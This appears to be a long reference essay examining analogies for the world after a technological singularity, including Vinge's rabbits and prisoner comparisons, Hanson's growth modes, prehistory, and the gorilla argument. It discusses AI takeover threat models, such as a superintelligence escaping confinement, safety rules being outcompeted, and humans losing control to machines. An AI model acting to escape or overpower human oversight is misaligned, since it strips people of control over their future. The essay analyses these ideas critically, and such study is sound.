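# Analogies for the world after a technological singularity, and what each one assumes

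## The singularity, and how an analogy carries assumptions

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when minds more capable than human ones begin to drive further progress, so that earlier models of human affairs stop working. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term this sense in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He had in mind superintelligences, which are minds or systems far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. No society has yet lived with one, so writers usually describe the world after the singularity by comparing it with something familiar, such as the rise of humankind, the way people treat animals, colonial conquest or the replacement of horses by engines. Each comparison brings assumptions about who acts and who is in control. Readers can adopt these assumptions without noticing, because they are true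 in the familiar case.

### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. Near an "essential" singularity, the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. In his tribute *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form people know. Ulam gives the idea one sentence and doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary technical progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity, and thought that without them there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

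The statistician I. J. Good outlined a mechanism for the singularity in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, in which a good enough machine designs a better machine and an "explosion" follows. Later writers quote the version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones again. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

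The conclusion also needs a premise about the size of the gains. If each generation of machines brought only half the improvement of the one before, the improvements would add up to a fixed total (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2) and the process would level off. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink so quickly, which is a claim about engineering that does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

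Good also attached a condition. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage often omit this condition, which shows that Good treated human control as an open question. In 1959 he had written that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

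Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. He names four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He writes that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but allows that it may never arrive. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, 1992 hardware might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Still, he thinks that if it can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, and a government that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else makes them first.

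Later in the essay, Vinge counts physical extinction among the possible outcomes and thinks it may not be the worst. He would like humans to become their own successors through ever closer links with computers, an approach he calls Intelligence Amplification. He had hoped to find this path clearly safer than building separate machines, but he admits that he did not.

He also separates two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" differs in kind from a human mind. He finds it hard to describe, and illustrates it by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

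### The opaque wall

Strong superhumanity prevents us from seeing what comes after the singularity. Vinge had made this point ten years earlier in the magazine *Omni*, where he likened the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage in its *Singularity* entry). The physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, says that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down there. The name "singularity" is therefore an analogy, and it implies that the difficulty lies in prediction.

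In his 1993 essay, Vinge reports that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set the most fantastic results millions of years ahead, but their careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future. The reason is presumably that people predict one another largely by asking what they would do in the other's place. This method fails with a much more capable mind, because anyone who could work out its every move would have to think as well as it does. Vinge got round the problem in his own space operas by inventing the Zones, regions of space where nature limits technology. He described them to Strange Horizons as "a very tunable restriction on progress".

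Vinge asks what happens a month or two, or a day or two, after the singularity, and answers, "I have only analogies to point to". The analogy he gives there is the rise of humankind, which he attributes elsewhere in the essay to thought being faster than natural selection.

An analogy can show something behind the wall only if the wall is not wholly opaque. Critics pressed Vinge on this in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and 13 did so. In the open debate that followed, Hanson (1998) reported in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, made the more modest claim that superhuman intelligence would yield progress that is "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) went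 further, writing that humans may be as ants to the later minds, but that ants successfully predict some of what humans do. His reply is also an analogy, and it doesn't specify which human behaviour the ants predict or whether that is the behaviour that matters to them.

The modest version of the claim is the one worth keeping, because it allows for argument about the world after the singularity and explains why so much of that argument relies on comparisons.

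### How an analogical argument works

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Philosophers call the known case the source and the case they want to learn about the target. The mapping pairs the parts of one with the parts of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form of the argument:

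1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target also has that feature, or one like it.

In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy about life on other planets. Like the Earth, they circle the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Since the Earth supports life, he argued, it is "not unreasonable" to think that they may too. These similarities lend the conclusion some support but don't guarantee it.

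John Maynard Keynes supplied terms for sorting the features compared in an analogy in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse built on them in 1966. The positive analogy consists of the features that source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences, or disanalogies. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source that are not yet known to have or lack a counterpart in the target. The feature that the argument tries to carry over always starts out in the neutral analogy. The neutral analogy was very large in Reid's argument about the planets, and John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument for that reason, while the logician Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because Reid claimed so little. The neutral analogy is also very large when the target is a superintelligence.

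Counting similarities and differences doesn't show whether an analogy supports its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example that compares "has the same colour as" among swans with "is congruent with" among line segments. The two relations have the same logical properties. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do, because the shared logical properties have no bearing on whether things gather.

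Hesse's remedy was to require that the shared features be causally linked to the inferred one in the source, and that the source and target not differ in any essential way. Her example is the theory of heat, which physicists developed by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. Conservation was central to the theory of flow, so Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved. The difficulty with her rule is the word "essential", because the same difference can defeat one argument from a comparison and leave another unaffected.

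In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Paul Bartha (2009) ties the test of an analogy to the particular argument and sets two conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature being inferred, which he calls the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy to rule it out. In practice, a critic can ask the defender to explain why the source turned out as it did, then check whether the target has the features that explanation depends on.

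An analogical argument that passes this test is usually only a starting point. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that analogical arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything better. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and added, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run the corresponding experiment on the singularity in advance. Evidence about existing AI systems can fill in some of the neutral analogy, but people have to rely on the comparison for longer than Franklin relied on his.

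### What a writer may use an analogy for

How much an analogy assumes depends largely on how strong a conclusion the writer wants to draw from it. An analogy used only as an illustration can help the reader picture a large gap in ability, for example, but it doesn't support any conclusion about what will happen.

An analogy can also show that something is possible, and a single case may be enough. If one species has come to dominate others without any of them intending it, then the claim that such things never happen is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slightly stronger use, in which an analogy gives sufficient grounds for taking an idea seriously and investigating it. Darwin, by his own account, used the breeding of domestic animals and plants this way, to make natural selection probable in "some very slight degree" before he tested it against the facts.

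Showing that an outcome is likely takes far more. The writer has to identify what caused the outcome in the source, give reasons to expect the same cause in the target, and address whatever might prevent it from working there. One vivid sentence can seem to serve all of these uses, and a reader who accepts it as an illustration may later remember it as a forecast.

### Four questions to put to an analogy

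The following questions, devised for this reference, help identify critical disanalogies. Each is about a factor that often explains why the source turned out as it did.

- Are the parties separate agents? Agency means the capacity to pursue aims and to make choices that change what happens. Two armies are separate agents. The cells of one body are not, or only barely.
- What gives one party power over the other? It may be intelligence, but also numbers, weapons, wealth or legal position. Control, the ability to decide an outcome or to stop or correct whoever is deciding it, can rest on any of these.
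- Did the weaker party shape the stronger one's aims? AI developers attempt this under the name of alignment, which means making a system's aims or behaviour match what its makers or users want.
- What does the weaker party keep? It may have something to trade, property, a vote or a way out. Some of these give it bargaining power, so that the stronger party gains by dealing with it.

### A worked example: rabbits, robins and chimpanzees

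After quoting Good, Vinge says that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequence of his idea. Vinge writes that people could not count an ultraintelligent machine as their tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". The analogy takes a relationship in which humans are the stronger party and uses it to describe one in which they are the weaker.

| Feature | Source: rabbits and humans | Target: humans and the machine | Part of the analogy |
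|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in intellectual ability | Very large | Very large, by Good's definition | Positive |
| Origin of the stronger party | Natural selection made humans; rabbits did not design them | Humans design and build the machine | Negative |
| Whether the weaker party can say what it wants done | No | Yes | Negative |
| Whether the stronger party has aims of its own | Yes | Not known | Neutral |
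| Whether the stronger party is the weaker one's tool | No | No, according to Vinge | The feature inferred |

Bartha's test begins with the source of the analogy, where the question is why humans are not the tools of rabbits. One explanation is that a mind cannot direct another mind that is far more able. Another is that rabbits did not build humans, had no purpose in mind for them and never had any means of setting their aims. A tool is something that someone makes or takes up for a purpose, and rabbits have done neither with humans. Both explanations fit the source equally well, because it includes both the large gap in ability and the lack of any design.

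The two explanations lead to different conclusions about the machine. If humans are not the tools of rabbits because humans are far more able, the conclusion carries over to the machine. If the reason is that rabbits did not design humans, it does not carry over, since people would build the machine for their own purposes and would try to determine what it aims at. Vinge's sentence therefore works as an argument only if this difference in design is irrelevant, which the rabbit comparison cannot show. The example of a boulder also counts against the first explanation, because a boulder is not the tool of rabbits either, though it has no intellect at all.

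The analogy has other gaps. Rabbits and humans are separate agents, but two of Vinge's four routes, the close interface and the improved brain, would not produce a second party for humans to lose control of. His sentence concerns only a machine of the type Good described. He also assumes that intelligence is enough to give power, and does not consider what else gives humans power over rabbits. Finally, humans would start with control of property, laws and power stations, which they could offer or withhold in a negotiation, while rabbits have nothing to bargain with.

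The sentence works as an illustration. It also shows that a mind can live among less capable minds without serving them, which is enough to correct anyone who thinks that machines are tools by nature. But Vinge writes that the machine "would not" be a tool, and he needs other support for a conclusion that strong.

To argue against confining the machine, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters, and Vinge argues that the prisoner would surely find a way to escape. This is another analogy, and it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. Vinge and Good disagree about whether the machine would want to.

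Vinge's argument about built-in rules does not have this defect. He thinks any rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine clearly less able than versions without them, and competition between people would then favour the dangerous versions. This reasoning takes into account that humans build the machine, because the harm comes from rivalry between the builders. Its weak point is the supposed loss of ability, which is easier to believe of rules that hold a machine back from what it would otherwise do than of Good's proposal, in which serving people is itself the machine's aim. Vinge gives no evidence of how large the loss would be, and a comparison with animals could not provide any. Later in the essay he acknowledges the builders' role again, writing that "We are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions, although, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear which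 nudge is the right one.

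## Human prehistory and earlier turning points

People alive today may relate to the world after the singularity as foragers, who lived by hunting and gathering, relate to the present world. This analogy compares the shift from foraging to farming and then to industry with the shift from the present to a world with superintelligence. Vinge's version starts earlier, with the rise of humankind, and puts animals in the place of foragers.

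Writers use the comparison to make three separate claims. The first is that change will speed up enormously. The second is that people today can no more foresee the later world than a forager could have foreseen a city. The third is about who will end up better or worse off. Each claim needs its own evidence, and accepting the first is not in itself a reason to accept the others.

### Thinking instead of dying

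The claim about pace rests on how quickly possible solutions can be tested. Natural selection tests a new trait in living animals, and it takes generations to show whether the trait leads to more offspring. Vinge describes this as the world acting "as its own simulator". Humans can test an action in their heads by imagining what would happen, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Computers could run the same kind of test much faster than brains do. Vinge concludes that the step from humans to superintelligence would be as radical as the step from animals to humans.

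Human prehistory supports only part of this argument. Anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks have traced modern human behaviour back some 300,000 years in Africa, according to a report in *Science* that Robin Hanson quotes in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago. People who could imagine what might happen therefore lived as foragers for well over 200,000 years, and on Hanson's estimates the human population doubled about once in that time. The ability to simulate was probably necessary for rapid progress, but people also needed settled places to store things, large numbers of people to learn from, and eventually writing.

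A superintelligence might likewise have to wait for things that thinking cannot speed up, such as growing a crop or building a factory. But it would start with the libraries, laboratories and factories that foragers lacked, so it might not face the same long delay.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) tries to measure how much faster the economy grew with each new way of life. He models the world economy over two million years as a series of growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a steady interval. His data are 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, and most come from the economic historian Brad DeLong.

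Hanson joins one mode to the next with what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution function. If x is the old mode's output and y is the new one's, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two outputs add up. The economy switches to the faster mode more abruptly when a is larger, and very gradually when a is close to zero. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which worked alongside farming and improved it.

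| Mode | Doubling time of world product | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times |

The extrapolation assumes one more speedup of the same size. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by 144 gives 16 days, and dividing by 246 gives just over 9 days. Hanson puts the range at 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year and become about 67 million times larger.

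The starting figure of 6.3 years comes from the model. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explains the gap by saying that the change to the industrial mode was still under way. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for general readers, he starts from 15 years instead and expects growth to speed up 60 to 250 times. He writes that the economy would double in "a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months.

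The choice of model changes the result much more. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponential curves, in which two steps replace the single industrial one. The doubling time falls from 860 years to 58 and then to 15, speed-ups of only about 15 times and 4 times. If the next step resembled one of these, the economy would double every one to four years. The two models fit the historical record almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, but the doubling times they allow for the future can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Hanson prefers the model that gives a doubling time of weeks. When he tested both on data up to 1900 alone, however, the sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century and his preferred model predicted 22-fold, while the actual growth was 37-fold.

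His dates for the next transition are even less precise, because they depend on how many times the economy doubles before a new mode takes over. Some of the dates (1963, 1976 and 1996) had already passed when he calculated them, and others fall between 2032 and 2162.

### Two transitions and poor data

Two past transitions are too small a sample to show whether a speed-up of 144 or 246 times is typical. Even the number of transitions depends on how the modeller divides up the past, as the four-curve model shows.

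The early figures are also weak. Hanson's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come, through DeLong, from the economist Michael Kremer. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traced them to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. For later centuries, What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind all six of the main population datasets as "educated guess-work". Kremer's estimates are also part of the data behind a rival account, his hypothesis that the growth rate has tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. A curve of that kind reaches infinity on a definite date. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted one to one to two thousand years of population figures and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has since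 slowed.

Nobody measured output before modern times. Estimates like DeLong's take the relationship between population growth and income per head in better-documented times and project it backwards, according to a post by the research centre Equitable Growth. The figures for the foraging and farming economies in Hanson's table are therefore mainly counts of people.

Errors in these counts affect the doubling times less than one might expect. Hanson's foraging era begins with about 10,000 people two million years ago and ends with about 4 million, which is between eight and nine doublings. If the starting number were ten times higher, there would be just over five doublings, and the average doubling time would rise from about 230,000 years to about 375,000. The extrapolated figure of 9 days would fall to between 5 and 6 days. The more serious problem is that any two population counts give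 an average doubling time, whether or not growth between them was steady. Garfinkel calls Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to Kremer's hypothesis, but thinks early growth was more likely a mess with a rough upper limit. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

Bartha's test also requires a reason why the jumps should be similar in size. Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain scale, which might explain when a jump happens but not how large it is. Garfinkel suspects that growth had different causes in each era. Human evolution may have driven much of it among foragers. Among farmers it came from clearing land and spreading better crops and animals, and industrial economies added fossil fuels and organised research. If the causes differed this much, the size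 of one jump is weak evidence about the size of the next.

Critics of Garfinkel's paper accept much of this. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in a comment on the paper that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy. He said he had only ever concluded "maybe, maybe not" from history, which he still considers a large change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. The economist David Roodman, in his reply to Garfinkel, found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all over. He added that Hanson's reasoning, if it holds, also applies after the next jump, so a growth mode in which the economy doubles in days could be followed within days by one in which it doubles in seconds.

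Garfinkel himself is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. That speedup shows that one era's growth rate does not limit the next era's, but it is not enough to support a forecast of doubling times measured in weeks. The abstract of the later version, Hanson (2000), says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

### What a forager could have foreseen

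Hanson begins his IEEE Spectrum article by claiming that today's economy would baffle a merchant from ancient Rome as much as Rome's economy would have baffled a caveman. The published text then says he expects people today to be similarly amazed by their grandchildren's economy. Hanson later called this a bit too bold, since his last draft had said only that they "might be".

Whether the caveman would be confounded depends on which caveman and what he has to predict. The *Science* report that Hanson quotes describes a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artefacts typical of much later sites. Someone who lived there might have guessed that more people would come to live in one place all year round. He could not have predicted writing, money or vaccination, because he lacked the concepts they are built from. But he could have correctly predicted from his own experience that people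 in the far future would get hungry and fall ill, love their children, quarrel over status and bury their dead.

That method works because the people of the future were human too. It fails with a superintelligence, as Vinge's opaque wall implies, so the forager is a poor guide to how much people today can foresee. The forager did not know what inventions and institutions would come. If Vinge is right about strong superhumanity, people today do not know that either, and they also do not know what the inhabitants of the later world will want.

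Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses the distant past to draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have "fake jobs" and play games to entertain themselves, since they have plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries. Altman hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that they will feel important to the people who do them. He describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back. He thinks the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, and that people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

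Altman and Vinge are partly describing the same history from different positions. Vinge compares its beginning with its end, and a forager set down in a modern city would indeed be lost. Altman describes the change as people lived through it. The change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries, so each generation had to adjust to only a small part of it, and life could have felt ordinary throughout even if the difference between beginning and end looks like a rupture.

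Altman's comfort depends on how long each step takes, however, because smooth change can still be too fast for people to live with. By Hanson's estimate, output in the farming era doubled about once every thirty generations. Altman himself considers what would follow if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or a month. At the faster of these rates, a person would have to absorb an eighty-year lifetime of change in eight months. Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything draws on job changes after the Industrial Revolution, which were slow enough that many workers could leave them to their children.

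Writers also disagree about whether the change has been smooth. Altman sees a single curve, while Hanson sees a few sharp changes of speed, and Garfinkel and Christiano could not settle which is right for the years before 1500. Some writers hold that the singularity has already happened. DeLong (2017) says in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* that work has changed so much since 1750 that our ancestors would hardly recognise its pattern and rhythm. On this view, people have been through one singularity and remained in charge of their affairs, which is encouraging as long as the next one also leaves people doing the work and making the decisions.

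The farmer example takes this for granted. The farmer would laugh at the jobs of human beings who eat well and live in a world arranged for their benefit. Altman also writes that the best path may be to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it will not. The farmer example cannot settle that dispute, because nothing in the farmer's history corresponds to a failure of alignment. Altman used the example again at an OpenAI event later in 2025. Futurism's *Altman Reality* took this as telling people worried about their jobs to stop worrying, because an imaginary farmer would think the jobs were fake anyway.

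### Who gained and who lost

"Foragers" covers groups with very different fates, and the forecast depends on which of them stands for people today.

*WEEK 2*, DeLong's (2026) outline of a class in economic history, says that foragers who took up farming got "shorter, sicker, and more unequal". The explanation, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that a better crop feeds more children, who grow up and need land of their own, so food per head falls back towards what people need to survive. Better technology therefore led to more people rather than better lives, and DeLong thinks that this remained true for the overwhelming majority until about 1500. His description averages over many regions and thousands of years, so it doesn't show that every farmer was worse off than every forager. But it does mean that the 246-fold speed-up in Hanson's table was in population growth, and that the health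 of the people who lived through it may have suffered as a result.

If people today are like these foragers, they will adopt the new technology themselves and their descendants will inherit the world it creates, but many generations may live worse before anyone lives better. One explanation for why the foragers took up farming is that nobody chose between the two ways of life as a whole. Each family took a small step that fed it through the next winter, and once the population had grown, there was too little wild land left for everyone to return to foraging.

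Farmers moved into the lands of other foragers. Geneticists can trace this in Europe by comparing DNA from the bones of foragers and early farmers. The first farmers of central Europe descended almost entirely from people who had spread from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, and local foragers contributed less than a tenth of their ancestry. The foragers' share rose over the next two thousand years as the groups mixed. In Britain, where farming arrived around 4000 BC, roughly three-quarters of the early farmers' ancestry was Anatolian. Most of the rest came from foragers their ancestors had mixed with on the continent, so Britain's own foragers contributed little.

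DNA shows who had descendants, but not why others had none. Population growth alone could explain much of the replacement of foragers by farmers. Suppose a region starts with equal numbers of each, and the farmers double every 900 years while the foragers' numbers stay level. After 4,500 years there are 32 farmers for every forager. If the two groups then merge completely, the foragers supply 3 per cent of the merged population's ancestry, even without any killing. In Britain the change took only a few centuries, too fast for this average growth rate. Heavy immigration must have played a part, and disease or violence may have too. Unlike later conquests by states, the change had no government directing it.

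In the bleakest analogy drawn from Hanson's numbers, humans are the foragers and machines are the farmers. The difference in growth rates is enough to make humans marginal, even if the machines aren't hostile. This assumes that both depend on the same limited resource, as foragers and farmers both depended on land.

Neanderthals fared worse than either group of foragers. They disappeared as a separate population about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe and Asia. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa owe about 2 per cent of their DNA to them. If humans met the same fate after a singularity, they would die out but pass on a small part of themselves to their successors. Researchers still dispute why Neanderthals disappeared, and the candidates include competition, climate, small numbers and absorption through interbreeding. Neanderthal brains were about as large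 as ours, so the case is weak evidence that a large gap in intelligence leads to extinction. Their genetic inheritance also depended on interbreeding, which is impossible between humans and machines.

The forecasts even rest on different standards of doing well. The first farmers multiplied but may have been miserable. A forager in Britain in 4100 BC may have had a better life than the farmers who arrived a century later, but left almost no descendants. Someone who cares about the survival of humanity will prefer to be compared to the farmers, but someone who cares how particular people live might not. Comparing us to "prehistoric people" leaves open which group is meant, so it isn't a forecast until the writer chooses one.

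### Unplanned change and human heirs

Nobody steered the change in any of these cases, which may not be true of a singularity. The people who first sowed wild grain could not have intended cities or taxation, and no one decided how quickly farming should spread. The cases therefore contain no counterpart to alignment, regulation or an agreement to slow down, and a forecast based on them leaves such efforts out. Companies build AI systems on purpose, and Altman can set out the order in which things should be done. This difference matters only if the builders can keep to a plan while they compete with one another, and Vinge thinks they cannot. If he is right, the outcome will be as unplanned as the spread of farming was, and prehistory is a better guide than the difference in foresight would suggest.

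The other shared feature is that human beings inherited the new world every time. Even where farmers replaced foragers, the newcomers needed the same food, warmth and company, and a forager's child raised among them could have become one of them. Particular groups of people lost out, but the world remained habitable for humans. Machines that ran the world might not need breathable air or farmland, and human prehistory provides no evidence about that possibility. The comparison fits better if superhuman minds come from improved brains or close links between people and computers, two of the routes Vinge describes, because the heirs would then be descended from people or would once have been people themselves. Even they might have grown too different from the rest of humanity for a forager to recognise them as like himself.

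## Gorillas and chimpanzees: whether greater intelligence brings control

In prehistory, human beings inherited every new world. A comparison with the other apes allows for a different heir. People now decide whether gorillas have forests to live in, and gorillas have no say in the matter. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) writes that the fate of humanity would depend in the same way on the actions of a machine superintelligence. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

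1. Humans control the fate of the other apes.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. Machines may come to exceed humans in the same respect.
4. If they do, the fate of humans will depend on the machines.

In support of the second premise, Bostrom points out that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. A modest advantage in general intelligence led to language, technology and complex social organisation, and the advantage compounded as each generation built on the achievements of the last.

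The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019) and posed it as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once much more intelligent machines exist. Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), calls his version the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page that sets out the argument and objections to it, states the conclusion most bluntly, that people will no longer decide what happens and that most of what could have made the future good will be lost. The page also quotes the writer Joe Carlsmith, who likes the comparison as a short explanation of AI risk but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

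### What the apes lacked

One objection to the idea that greater intelligence brings control, listed by AI Impacts, is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them in any sense. Among animals in general, greater intelligence does not bring greater control. Only humans have anything like control over other species, so whatever explains that control is probably unique to humans.

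The length of the foraging era also suggests that a better brain was not enough to give humans control over other apes. Early humans presumably had roughly the same capacity to learn as people today, but no band of foragers could have decided the fate of every gorilla.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) concludes that human power came more from interaction between people than from individual brainpower. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees have better working memory and can beat people at some video games. According to Vinding, humans stand out because they can learn language, rely heavily on learning from others, and cooperate closely within their groups. Over thousands of years, these traits produced symbolic language rich enough for science, and technology that each generation could improve.

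Bostrom would accept much of this history, because culture is already part of his explanation. He thinks fairly small changes in the brain let people accumulate information over generations. Vinding accepts that the brain matters, since any educated person can learn some physics and no chimpanzee can. They disagree about what a better brain achieves by itself. If Vinding is right, a single brilliant machine would achieve little alone, just as a single brilliant forager would have. He therefore thinks one AI system is unlikely to suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

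But a machine would start with access to written knowledge that the forager lacked. Human culture gave people an advantage over chimpanzees partly because chimpanzees cannot read. AI systems learn from human writing, and today's systems have already memorised large parts of the internet, so people can't count on keeping this advantage to themselves.

Vinding also argues that the step from chimpanzees to modern humans cannot happen again, because it was a step from no science and no cumulative technology to some of each. Once physicists can predict the motion of the planets accurately, a greater mind can only refine their predictions. He quotes Robin Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people already know a good deal about minds in general.

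This objection is reasonable against Vinge's opaque wall but weaker against the gorilla argument, because people can understand something without being able to control it. For example, people who can forecast the height of a flood to the centimetre may still lose their houses. Vinding's two examples also leave room for other abilities that humans lack entirely, perhaps including the ability to copy a mind along with everything it has learned.

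### Culture that machines could copy

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from the AI company Google DeepMind, examines how AI might develop from roughly the level of a typical person to superintelligence. Its standard for superintelligence already takes account of human cooperation, because the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system must also do this perhaps ten times faster.

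The report lists several advantages of digital minds that bear on Vinding's explanation. An operator can copy a program together with its memory, so the new instance immediately has everything the old one learned, whereas a surgeon needs years to teach her skill to pupils who each start near the beginning. Instances of the same system can also pool their learning as they go. Each one works out from its own experience how its internal settings should change, and all of them adopt the average of those changes. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of such systems would eventually evolve much faster than human culture, which is limited by how slowly speech and writing convey information.

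The number of instances could also grow quickly. The report multiplies yearly gains in hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times) to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, so where one instance can run today, there could then be more instances than there are people. The report estimates that if investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed task would still fall by a factor of at least four a year, or about a million over a decade. Both figures assume that recent trends continue for ten years, and larger models could use up much of the gain.

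If Vinding is right that humans became powerful by cooperating and learning from others, these advantages make the comparison with apes more worrying. Machines might be better than humans at both, even if each machine is not much cleverer than a person.

This reply has limits. Genewein and colleagues note that a system can't always learn to make good decisions from records of another agent's actions, and that the behaviour of large groups of AI agents is poorly understood. A thousand copies of one system are more likely than a thousand different people to all make the same mistake. The copies also need chips and electricity, and people own and run the supply of both. The report describes superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and leaves the place of humans among such systems outside its scope. It gives reasons to expect great collective ability, but doesn't try to establish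 who would be in control.

### From intelligence to power

In the gorilla argument, "intelligence" can mean either cognitive ability, such as reasoning, planning and learning, or the ability to achieve goals in general. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding complains that people often conflate the two when they discuss superintelligence.

Each meaning makes one premise easy to accept and another hard. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then humans control gorillas because they are better at getting what they want, which is close to true by definition. But to exceed humans "in the same respect", a machine would then need not only a good mind but also whatever else humans use to achieve their goals, including factories, energy supplies and legal authority. If intelligence is cognitive ability, it is much easier to imagine a machine with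 more of it. But the second premise then becomes a historical claim that cognitive ability was enough to produce human control, and the long gap between the first modern brains and modern technology counts against that claim.

Vinding illustrates the gap by imagining that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. Many machines already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so even the least efficient of these could improve by a factor of less than seven.

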